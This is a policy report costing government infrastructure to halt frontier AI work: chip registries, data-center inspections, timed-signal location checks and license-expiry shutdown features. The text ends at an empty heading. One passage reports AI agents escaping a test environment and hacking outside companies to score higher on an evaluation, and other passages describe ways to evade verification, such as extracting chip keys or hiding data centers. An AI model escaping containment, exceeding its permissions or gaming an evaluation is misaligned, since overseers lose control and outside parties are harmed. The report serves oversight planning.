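# The costs of AI halt-readiness infrastructure for governments, chipmakers and investors

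## What halt-readiness infrastructure is and who pays for it

Halt-readiness infrastructure is the legal, administrative and technical means that would let governments stop frontier AI work. It would be in place before any decision to halt, and a government could build it without ever ordering one. Frontier AI means the most capable models of the day, which a small number of companies train on very large numbers of specialized chips. The infrastructure would include an official record of who owns those chips, inspectors with a right to enter data centers, equipment that monitors what the data centers compute, and perhaps features inside the chips that report on their use or limit it.

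Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, call halt-readiness infrastructure an "Off Switch". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that even people who see no need for a halt should want the world to be able to carry one out, since the same abilities would help against terrorism and geopolitical instability. MIRI expects catastrophe on the present course and also wants the halt itself. For everyone else, the argument depends on cost. Someone who thinks a halt unlikely may still accept the switch if it costs little, but may reasonably refuse if building it makes data centers harder to finance or sets off a rush to buy chips.

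### Why the controls act on chips

Developers train a model by running arithmetic operations on AI chips, which are processors made for training or running large models. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ operations, GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as many, and another 10,000-fold increase is possible by 2030. A training run of that size would need a data center with 5 gigawatts of power and tens of millions of H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

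The United Nations science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing as detectable because it fills large buildings, excludable because one party can withhold it from another, and quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Data and algorithms lack the first two properties because anyone can copy them.

Governments could monitor AI development by looking for data centers or by tracking chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips, because developers can increasingly split one training run across many sites, a determined state could hide a data center, and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch from the factory onward. The drawback is that governments would also have to account for small sites. Requiring registration of every data center that draws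 more than 1 megawatt, enough for roughly 1,000 H100s, would cover thousands to tens of thousands of facilities, while a 2023 estimate put the number above 10 megawatts at about 500 worldwide. Much of the system's cost depends on where governments set that threshold.

### The components and how ready they are

The fullest inventory comes from three MIRI researchers, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They list 35 interventions and grade the technological readiness of each. A grade of high means that no technological hurdle stands in the way, medium that real-world use still needs significant effort, and low that not even a working prototype exists. Fifteen get a high grade, twelve a medium and eight a low. The 18 that act directly on computing are these:

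| Aim | High readiness | Medium readiness | Low readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Tracking shipments through makers and distributors; periodic data-center inspections; continuous data-center monitoring | Gathering computing into declared data centers | Location tracking by chip features |
| Controlling chip production | Spotting new chip factories; verifiably shutting factories down | Restricting equipment and materials; inspecting factories | Checking that new chips carry the required features |
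| Controlling chip use | Setting limits on training computation; monitoring or restricting at the data center | Setting capability limits; choosing which data centers to monitor; chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Monitoring through chip features; monitoring through software; controls on consumer devices |

The other 17 concern models and people. They include mandatory reporting of what models can do (high), protection for whistleblowers (high), security against theft of model weights (medium), and AI systems that audit AI developers (low). A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model.

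In the table, the checks that a person with a right of entry can do in person are ready, while those that depend on a chip's own reports are not. One example is location verification, which checks that a chip is where its owner says it is. An inspector can do this by reading serial numbers. In the remote method, the chip answers signals from servers at known places, and the delay of each answer limits how far away the chip can be. But the chip has to sign its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can fake the location. Scher and Thiergart rated this timed-signal method highly feasible, with two to four years of work, but they assumed political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks and called their own estimates very optimistic.

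The high grade for data center monitoring also needs qualifying, because it covers blunt tools such as kill switches and caps on the data flowing between groups of chips. Such caps would let the chips answer users' questions but make a large joint training run impractical. Full workload verification, which means checking what a data center computes without seeing its secrets, is harder. One approach is recomputation, in which a verifier re-runs a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. This requires a data center that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

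Engineers have made progress since those grades were given. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes the hardware firm's pilot of recomputation on a rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification tools and publishes the failures. The one-rack pilot counts as a prototype but is far from a working system.

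How soon a measure could be ready is a poor guide to its cost. Inspections could begin almost at once, but inspectors' wages must be paid every year. A chip feature takes years of engineering and then adds a cost to each chip, but it needs fewer people on site. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. A government in a hurry would therefore pay for inspectors, while one with more time might pay for engineers instead.

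### The letter and Plan A

Two events in July 2026 turned halt-readiness from a specialist topic into a policy question. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

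A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers on the first day, all from companies building frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to back an international effort on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The tools are for slowing AI if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The request was for readiness, so people who disagree about whether to slow down could all sign it.

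Earlier that month the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, had published *AI 2040*. It details "Plan A", a scenario the group recommends but does not predict, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of it and favors it, summarizes how the plan would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move them into data centers that each side can audit. The forecasters think customer records and the size of data centers would reveal 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to become decisive. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.

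In a later Astral Codex Ten post, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander lists the duties this would create. Chip factories, chip buyers and data centers would all register with the government and accept inspections, creating a chip registry, an official record of which AI chips exist, who owns them and where they are. Owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centers would have to meet high cybersecurity standards, and those that train models would have to publish basic facts about their training runs and be able to prove what code they run. Eventually the chips would carry software that lets either government halt their work at any time. Plan A is meant to pace AI development, which would continue under a ceiling that both countries raise together, but the halt software would work equally well for a full stop.

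Phones and laptops stay outside these rules. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do in secret. A reader in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a more serious worry, that researchers who go on publishing freely will find a learning algorithm so efficient that modest hardware suffices. Another reader replied, without supporting the figure, that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, and others pointed out that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress. Barnett and colleagues accept enough of the worry to include limits on research in their inventory. As algorithms improve, smaller data centers become dangerous and governments have to watch more of them, so the cost of monitoring would tend to rise over time.

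### Standing, activation and indirect costs

Plans for a halt differ in how much they cost and when. Under the chip production moratorium that Barnett and colleagues describe, governments would stop production of new advanced chips and would mainly need to confirm that a few dozen factories had complied. Preparing for this would cost little, but chipmakers would face ruinous losses as soon as it began.

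The standing cost is what governments and companies pay to build and maintain the ability to halt, whether or not anyone uses it. Part of that cost is for network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable so that a verifier can check it. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on a data center's outside connections would cost under 0.01 percent of the facility's cost, and taps on its internal traffic roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent.

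The activation cost is what people lose if a halt happens. In a model from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, a 100-megawatt US data center that opens one year late loses more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5 percent of its total value. This is only a rough guide to the losses from a halt. Chips already installed would keep aging while idle, whereas a ban on training alone might still let the data center serve customers.

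Indirect costs arise when people change their behavior in response to the infrastructure. A lender who thinks a halt has become more likely may ask for a larger risk premium, the extra return for bearing a risk. A company that expects a registry next year may buy chips this year. These costs can begin on the day a government announces its plans and can persist for decades even if no halt occurs.

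The table below assigns each cost to whoever would pay it first. Data-center owners include hyperscalers (the largest owners, such as Microsoft and Amazon) and neoclouds (younger companies, such as CoreWeave, that rent out AI chips they often bought with debt).

| Who | Standing cost | Activation cost | Indirect cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Registry, inspectors, verification research | Enforcement, lost tax revenue, perhaps compensation | Less oversight if computing moves abroad |
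| Chipmakers | Chip features, sales records, factory inspections | Lost sales | A rush of early orders, then a slump |
| Data-center owners | Monitoring equipment, security, hosting inspectors | Idle chips while debts and rents fall due | Dearer borrowing |
| AI developers | Reporting, record-keeping, audits | Abandoned training runs, delayed products | Scarcer funding, dearer computing |
| Investors | Lower returns where companies absorb the costs | Losses on shares and loans | Falling prices for assets exposed to a halt |

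Whoever pays first for halt-readiness infrastructure can often pass the cost on. Demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply, so it could probably pass most of the cost of a new chip feature to buyers, who would pass some of it to their own customers. Alexander guesses that Plan A's rules would change chip prices by "a few percent", though he says he does not know. Governments could shift costs too. Curl (2024) calculates in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* that audit fees of about $200,000 from each of some 45 leading AI companies would raise around $10 million a year. He also notes that the International Maritime Organization charges its members according to the tonnage of their merchant fleets. The obvious counterpart for AI would be a levy on registered chips.

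### What exists already

The marginal cost of halt-readiness excludes what governments and companies would spend anyway, and they already spend money on some of the same infrastructure because of export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, has its own reasons to track where chips go. In January 2026 the US government made the sale of certain chips to China conditional on bank-style identity checks of customers, checks on the customers' own customers, and tests of the chips at an independent laboratory. Astral Codex Ten compares these rules with Plan A's. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes further checks on where exported chips are and who uses them, which the think tank judges feasible in about a year. If the US required location verification on exported chips, as the Chip Security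 Act introduced in Congress in 2025 would, the marginal cost of halt-readiness would no longer include that verification.

Export controls overlap only partly with halt-readiness because they apply to foreign buyers, while a halt would also have to cover American data centers and the work they do. The government has little existing capacity for that. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its AI testing and standards body, has an operating budget of $15 million, while the think tank IFP estimates that it needs $84 million a year for the tasks in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The extra $69 million would not count toward the marginal cost of halt-readiness if Congress provided it for unrelated reasons, but part of it would count otherwise. Estimates could therefore differ by that part even before they include the cost of inspectors.

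### The yardstick

Nobody appears to have published a total for the whole system. The nearest figure is Curl's $50 million to $500 million a year for an international body that enforces AI standards, which he derived from the budgets of organizations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. It leaves out national inspectors, chip features and what companies would spend on compliance.

Figures for industry spending are easier to find. The research firm TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies, five American and four Chinese, to make $957 billion of capital investments in 2026, more than double the year before, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta alone spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the year, according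 to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). These totals cover all capital spending, so they overstate spending on AI data centers.

The top of Curl's range is about 0.05 percent of $957 billion. Private costs could be far larger. TrendForce expects the AI server market to approach $920 billion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). As an illustration, 3 percent of that market, one reading of Alexander's few percent, would be about $28 billion a year. That is too high, because servers contain much besides AI chips, but even a third of it would be more than 18 times the largest budget in Curl's range.

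## What registries and inspectors cost governments

Most of a government's spending on halt-readiness infrastructure would be wages for the people who keep the chip registry, read companies' reports, visit data centers, look for undeclared sites, and carry out any halt order. The closest thing to an official US estimate of the cost is $12 million over six years, from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress. That figure covers only a small part of this work.

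### The Chip Security Act estimate

The Chip Security Act would make exporters of advanced AI chips adopt security measures, such as location trackers or on-site audits. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the extra work to occupy 10 full-time employees at the Bureau of Industry and Security. At an average of $240,000 each, they would cost $2.4 million in a full year.

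Those ten people would finish the regulations, process license applications, identify exporters who sell without a license, and write reports to Congress. CBO does not list inspections among their tasks. If BIS chose on-site audits as one of the security measures, exporters would have to arrange them, so the cost would fall outside the agency's budget. The bill also covers only exports, and the $240,000 covers compensation but not travel or equipment.

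CBO's estimate also omits most of the companies' own costs. Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, CBO checks whether a bill would impose duties, or mandates, on private companies that cost more than a threshold, which is $214 million in 2026. Exporters of advanced AI chips already need a license, and the law does not presume that BIS will grant one. CBO therefore does not treat a license condition, such as a location check, as a mandate, and the estimate excludes the cost of meeting it, however high. The only private mandate that CBO counts would require companies that make, sell or transfer advanced chips without needing a license to give BIS information on request. CBO expects them to have that information already and puts the cost below the threshold.

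A law that registered chips inside the United States would probably be treated differently. An American company needs no export license to buy chips for a data center in Virginia, so a duty to register them would look like an ordinary mandate, and CBO would have to compare its cost with the $214 million threshold. The official cost of a full halt-readiness bill could therefore be much higher than the Chip Security Act's, partly because the estimate would include costs that are now left out.

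### Registering chips and reading reports

Setting up the registry should be one of the cheaper jobs. The few companies that design and sell AI chips already keep customer records, which Plan A's forecasters rely on to find most existing chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ten ways to check compliance, cites the US Drug Supply Chain Security Act as a precedent. The Act lays out steps toward an electronic system that traces certain prescription drugs package by package. A chip registry could work similarly if every AI chip had a unique identifier, and it would have far fewer items to track.

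Upkeep costs more, because owners resell chips, move them between buildings and scrap them when they fail. Owners have to report each change, and somebody has to check sellers' reports against buyers'. Suppose every registered data center files a report each quarter and an official spends half a day on each one. With 500 sites, this would take about five people and cost $1.1 million a year at CBO's rate of pay. A 1-megawatt threshold could cover 10,000 sites, which would take about 92 people and cost $22 million a year. Software could reduce the staff and money needed by screening routine reports.

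Reports from AI developers need more expert readers, because an official who receives a summary of a training run has to judge whether the model is dangerous. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, already does this kind of work. The Institute for Progress (IFP) arrived at a figure of $84 million a year for the center by estimating the staff each group of tasks would need, after talking to AI evaluation organizations and looking at staffing in Britain's AI Security Institute. The largest item is $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards. Running the evaluations and monitoring the field costs $13.7 million, sharing results and working on international standards $10.2 million, and recruiting experts into government $3.5 million. The rest goes to support staff, computing, contracts and overhead.

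When Anthropic and OpenAI released models with a marked jump in hacking ability in 2026, the White House hurriedly assembled a task force, and the agency that protects critical infrastructure still lacked access to Anthropic's model weeks later. IFP argues that a government with its own experts would have seen this coming. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it matched the share of government spending that Britain devotes to its institute. That comparison is weak evidence of need, and less persuasive than the staffing estimate, because the work of testing a model does not grow with the size of the country's budget.

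Officials and members of Congress have put forward a wide range of other figures:

| Annual funding for CAISI | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | Roll Call |
| 2026 operating budget, including a share of a two-year loan | $15 million | IFP |
| House Science Committee bill, 2027–2032 | $20 million | Roll Call |
| IFP's "limited" version | $26 million | IFP |
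| Administration's 2027 request | $28 million | Gates and Szakal |
| America First Policy Institute's recommendation | $50–100 million | IFP |
| IFP's "equipped" version | $84 million | IFP |
| Amendment to the House bill, withdrawn | $100 million | Roll Call |

Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, proposed the $100 million amendment, then withdrew it and conceded that nobody could yet know what the center needs, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation from the standards agency that houses CAISI, includes the administration's request, which would expand CAISI while cutting the agency's laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

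In an August 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress called $84 million and 184 staff "a minimum bar" and said that managing a coordinated response would probably need substantially more. The money would help a government decide whether a halt is warranted, but it would not pay for a registry or data center inspections, because the institute did not price either one. The institute also wants CAISI to place staff inside the leading AI companies, which would be closer to inspection than anything CAISI does today.

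### What BIS spends on checking

The United States already has a small inspectorate for exported technology. Officers from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) make end-use checks to verify that exported items are used as US licenses and regulations require (Kamlager-Dove 2026, *Export Controls Enforcement Act*, a proposed House amendment). The agency had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025 (Axios 2025, *BIS head defends budget hike request*). By July 2026 it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65, its head told Congress (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). They must cover all controlled goods, not only AI chips.

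The 2026 spending bill gives BIS $235 million (Senate Appropriations Committee, *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*). The ten extra people in CBO's estimate would add about 1 percent to that. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports in *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* that the agency asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027, including 290 more domestic enforcement agents. The Senate's version would provide $414.2 million (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). Both 2027 sums are proposals, since the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still circulating the text as a draft on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year.

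CBO's pay rate of $240,000 is too low for a working inspector, judging by either Kessler's testimony or IFP's rate for a technical expert. According to Kessler's testimony, the enforcement unit has $122 million for 299 positions in 2026, or about $410,000 each. The 2027 request is $301 million for 669 positions, or about $450,000 each. These averages are crude, because the budgets also cover non-wage costs and some posts may be vacant. But an inspectorate would have non-wage costs too, since its staff would travel, carry equipment and sometimes live abroad. IFP's rate is about $350,000, based on a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and overhead.

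Governments could not rely on fines to make up the difference. BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, well over twice what its enforcement unit costs in a year. But CBO records penalties as government revenue, and BIS can spend only a portion of them without a new vote by Congress. A registry that worked well would also leave few violations to punish.

### A worked example of inspection

No government has published a budget for inspecting AI data centers, so this estimate rests on assumptions. If inspectors visited 500 sites four times a year and each visit took 25 inspector-days (for example, five people for five days), the visits would take 50,000 inspector-days a year. At about 217 working days per person, that is 230 people in the field full time. Doubling that number to allow for preparation, travel and writing up gives 460 staff. They would cost about $110 million a year at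 CBO's $240,000 each, or about $207 million at BIS's requested rate of $450,000.

Some of these assumptions have support. The 500 sites match the 2023 estimate of data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts. That estimate is old, and one country acting alone would have fewer sites to visit. But the 10-megawatt threshold may be too high. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government trying to evade an agreement could spread one training run across several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. At roughly 1,000 H100s per megawatt, each site would draw about 5 megawatts and fall below the threshold.

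The 25 inspector-days depend on what inspectors do at the site. According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors would compare chip identifiers with the declared inventory, read the chips' activity logs, add up the site's computing power, check for tampering, and review the records of large training runs. Reading every serial number would be possible only at smaller sites. A 10-megawatt data center holds about 10,000 chips, or 400 per inspector-day, while a 1-gigawatt data center holds about a million, or 40,000 per inspector-day.

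At large sites, inspectors would have to check a random sample of chips. If 1 percent of the declared chips were missing, 300 checks would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), whether the site held ten thousand chips or a million. But 1 percent of a million is 10,000 chips, enough to matter. Detecting a shortfall of 1,000 chips in a million with the same confidence would take about 3,000 checks. Even that should fit within 25 inspector-days, so the length of a visit need not grow in proportion to the size of the site. Sampling finds only missing chips, so inspectors would still have to walk the whole building to look for undeclared ones.

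Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which of them drive the cost. All of these figures are illustrations.

| Scenario | Staff | Yearly cost at $240,000 each | Yearly cost at $450,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 sites, one visit a year | 115 | $28 million | $52 million |
| **500 sites, four visits a year** | **460** | **$110 million** | **$207 million** |
| The same, but with two inspectors always present at the 20 largest sites | about 640 | $154 million | $289 million |
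| The same, plus 5,000 small sites that each get five inspector-days a year | 690 | $166 million | $311 million |
| 500 sites, monthly visits | 1,380 | $331 million | $621 million |
| 5,000 sites, four full visits a year | 4,600 | $1.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 500 sites, two inspectors always present | about 5,000 | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion |

The choice among the disputed pay rates changes the total by a factor of less than two, while the number of sites and whether inspectors visit or stay can each change it tenfold. Permanent presence is expensive because staffing one post in three shifts every day of the year takes about five people. A government could avoid most of the cost by varying inspections by site size. Adding 5,000 small data centers costs about $55 million at CBO's rate if each gets a single short visit, and roughly 20 times as much if each gets the full inspection regime.

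Cameras could also replace some visits. Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors count the chips once and install security cameras to make sure none leave. The number of visits would then depend on how much each government trusts the cameras.

Arms control offers precedents for most of these arrangements, though on a smaller scale. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, compared with 2,000 visits in the example above. The earlier START I treaty allowed continuous monitoring of particular facilities. The international body that polices the chemical weapons ban adjusts its inspections to the danger of the chemicals on site and can carry out challenge inspections at short notice when someone suspects a violation. The nuclear test-ban treaty is not in force, so its inspections have yet to begin. A member country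 would have to request each one, and the search area could cover up to 1,000 square kilometers.

Curl puts the cost of an international AI body at $50 million to $500 million a year. In the example, quarterly visits to 500 sites would cost an amount in the lower half of that range at either pay rate. Keeping inspectors permanently at all 500 would cost more than twice the top of the range.

### Finding what nobody declared

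Inspectors can check only the sites they know about. Intelligence agencies have to find the others, and Wasil and colleagues describe several methods that don't need the suspected country's permission. Satellites can detect the heat and cooling equipment of a large data center. Electricity use can reveal a site's size, customs records can show a surge of chips into a region whose declared sites don't need them, and banks can flag unusual purchases. All of these methods have known weaknesses. For example, a government could put a data center inside a power plant to hide its electricity use, or buy chips through shell companies.

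The equipment for most of this monitoring already exists, so the extra cost is mainly analysts. IFP wants the US intelligence agencies to form a joint team on Chinese technology, hire private AI specialists to help interpret the intelligence collected, and develop ways to monitor computing without the other side's cooperation. It gives no cost estimate, and intelligence budgets are largely secret. For example, 100 analysts at IFP's figure of $350,000 each would cost $35 million a year. New satellites or sensors would cost far more, but a government would probably want them for other reasons too.

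Whistleblowers may be the cheapest source of information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial wrongdoing between 10 and 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three whistleblowers received $83 million of a $415 million settlement for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds. A similar program for reporting hidden data centers would largely pay for itself when the offender was a company that a court could fine. It would work less well against a foreign government, which could stop its employees from contacting anyone.

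### Staff who can act on a halt order

An inspectorate designed for routine visits would struggle to cover every site on the day of a halt. In the worked example, inspectors are at only about 46 of the 500 sites on a working day. If the agency sent out all 460 staff in pairs, including those who normally do the paperwork, it could reach 230 sites. Putting two people at every site on the first day would take 1,000 people.

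A government could cover the gap more cheaply than by hiring another 540 inspectors. IFP thinks the threat of legal action might be enough to enforce rules on American companies today, without any new technology. If so, most sites would obey an order, and inspectors could confirm compliance over the following weeks. A government could also train officers from other agencies. Two weeks of training a year for 540 borrowed officers would take about 25 staff-years, or $6 million at CBO's rate. Neither approach would satisfy a foreign government that wanted its own inspectors on site at once.

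Keeping skilled people is harder. Someone who can judge whether a data center has really stopped training a model could earn far more at an AI company, and IFP says senior researchers would need salaries above the normal federal ceiling. Few would stay for years in a job that consisted of waiting. Giving them everyday work, such as testing models or checking exports, could help keep them and would lower the marginal cost of being ready for a halt, but it can also crowd out preparation. Kessler told Congress that his enforcement officials already have more cases and leads than they can handle.

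A halt order would also need technical findings that others believe. IFP says managing the pace of AI will be impossible without a state authority that other governments, industry and the public trust. It wants CAISI to have autonomy and a direct line to a senior official. In November 2026 the center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). More money would let the center hire, but companies and foreign governments would still have little reason to accept a halt based on findings they could not read.

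## What it costs to build location and shutdown features into chips

Governments could spend less on inspectors if chips reported their own location or stopped working when a license ran out. Engineers could add these features to the software of existing chips, to a security module beside the chip, or to the circuits of a new design. Software is the cheapest and quickest option, but also the easiest for a chip's owner to get around.

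### Software, modules and new silicon

Nvidia already offers a free software version, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025. The tool runs on a customer's servers and uses server readings and signal delays to judge whether the chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 chips so far, roughly what a single 100-megawatt data center could hold if they were H100s. Nvidia has not said when the requirement begins or what happens to a neocloud that refuses.

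Software can add location checks to only some of the chips that customers have already installed. Fleet Intelligence relies on attestation, in which a chip signs a report about itself with a secret key. Nvidia supports this only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, points to working prototypes on the older H100. Those prototypes would still need Nvidia's support before thousands of customers could depend on them.

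A security module is a small separate processor on the same circuit board, like the trusted platform modules in most office computers. It would hold the secret keys and control something the main chip needs, such as its power supply or start-up code. The chipmaker could add one without redesigning the main chip. Technicians could in principle add modules to existing servers, but they would have to open each one, and an owner could later remove the module undetected unless it had a seal that showed tampering.

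A new chip design would put the keys and the license check inside the chip, where an owner would need a laboratory to reach them. It would not change chips already sold, so governments would need inspectors for those. If the world's installed computing power doubled every year and nobody retired old chips, the chips sold before the change would still make up a quarter of the total after two years and an eighth after three.

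The development times below for modules and new silicon are rough estimates. The longest is based on Scher and Thiergart's estimate of two to four years for timed-signal location checks, a timeline they called very optimistic.

| Level | What it adds | Development time | Works on installed chips? | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software or firmware (the low-level code that starts and runs a chip) | Location and identity reports; license checks that a cooperative owner will leave in place | Already on sale for location; perhaps a year for licenses | Partly | Free to Nvidia's customers; Nvidia's own cost unknown |
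| Security module | Protected keys; a way to block start-up or cut power | One to two years | Only by opening each server | No figure from any chipmaker |
| New silicon | Keys and license checks inside the chip | Two to four years or more | No | No figure from any chipmaker |

### What a timed signal can prove

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip and receives the signed answer 5 milliseconds later, the signal has covered at most 1,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometers. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers away, would need at least about 45 milliseconds to answer. Slow equipment or an indirect route makes a chip look farther away than it is. A chip can look nearer only if someone extracts its key and answers from another machine.

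Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of the method at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That is usually enough for export controls, which depend mainly on which country a chip is in. In a halt, inspectors would have to know which building to visit, and at 20 miles the method cannot reliably tell neighboring data centers apart. It also cannot show who is using the chip, which may be rented to a customer on another continent.

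The servers that send the signals would be cheap. If 200 of them cost $10,000 a year each, the total would be $2 million a year, or 40 cents a chip for 5 million chips. Following up failed checks might cost about as much. If 1 chip in 1,000 failed each year because of a bad connection or a repair, and an official spent half a day on each case, the 5,000 cases would occupy about 12 people and cost $2.8 million at the Congressional Budget Office's rate of pay. These figures are illustrative, but the assumptions would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more for the costs to matter to a chip's price.

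### Remote licensing and shutdown

A shutdown feature could work by command or by expiry. With a command, the chip stops when it receives a signed message, so an owner who expects a halt can defeat the feature by disconnecting the chip from the network. With expiry, the chip needs a new signed license at regular intervals, such as every month, and stops if it doesn't get one, so disconnecting it would not prevent a halt. With monthly licenses, a halt could take up to a month to reach every chip. Daily licenses would be faster, but owners would depend on the license office always being online.

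Expiry also suits an agreement between rivals, such as Plan A, because a chip that needed both governments' signatures would stop if either government withheld its signature. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander concedes that Plan A's halt software may not be ready in time and says that cruder kill switches would have to be used until it is.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who helped design the Chip Security Act, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted to prevent chips without a proper export license from starting up. The Act does not include this requirement, but Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A chip would have to pass the license check before it could connect.

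Firmware could add such a check to existing chips, but only if owners installed the update and did not restore the older version. American hyperscalers would probably comply, but a government that had smuggled its chips would not, so an agreement between rivals would probably need modules or new silicon.

### The cost per chip

The extra cost of a feature has three parts. The chipmaker spends a fixed sum F on design and testing and spreads it over N chips. Each chip needs added parts that cost m. The feature may also slow the chip by a fraction o, and a buyer who pays the price P for a chip that is slower by o loses about o × P of value. The cost per chip is therefore

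F/N + m + oP.

Suppose the design costs $100 million and the chipmaker sells 5 million chips at $30,000 each. Suppose also that the added parts cost $20 per chip and the features slow the chip by 0.5 percent. The design then adds $20 per chip, the parts another $20 and the slowdown $150. The total is $190, or 0.6 percent of the price, and nearly four-fifths of it is lost performance.

None of these inputs comes from a chipmaker, so it helps to change them one at a time:

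| Change to the illustration | Cost per chip | Share of price |
|---|---|---|
| None | $190 | 0.6% |
| No slowdown | $40 | 0.1% |
| 2 percent slowdown | $640 | 2.1% |
| Design costs $1 billion | $370 | 1.2% |
| Chipmaker sells only 200,000 chips | $670 | 2.2% |
| Software only: $20 million to develop, no added parts, no slowdown | $4 | 0.01% |

A location check should slow a chip very little, because the chip only has to sign a short message now and then. A license check at start-up should also have little effect. A feature that continuously measured or encrypted the chip's work would slow it more. A mandate would cost small chip designers more per chip than it would cost Nvidia, because they would spread the design cost over fewer chips.

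Alexander's guess of "a few percent" is higher, but it covers all of Plan A's chip rules, not only features in the chips. For chip features alone to reach 3 percent, with the other inputs unchanged, the slowdown would have to be about 2.9 percent. Alexander also notes that the price of a given amount of chip performance falls about 30 percent a year. At that rate, a 3 percent increase would cancel about a month of progress, and a 0.6 percent increase about a week.

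At $190 per chip, putting new silicon in 5 million chips would cost $950 million, about five to nine times as much as quarterly inspections at 500 data centers in the earlier example. Even with no slowdown, it would cost $200 million, about as much as the inspections. Software would cost $20 million. On these numbers, a government that wanted to save money would use software where it trusted the owners and inspectors where it didn't. New silicon would be worth its price mainly where inspectors could not go, or where a government needed to stop chips from a distance. But chipmakers and their customers would pay for new silicon, so a government might prefer it even if it cost more overall.

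### What the Chip Security Act would require

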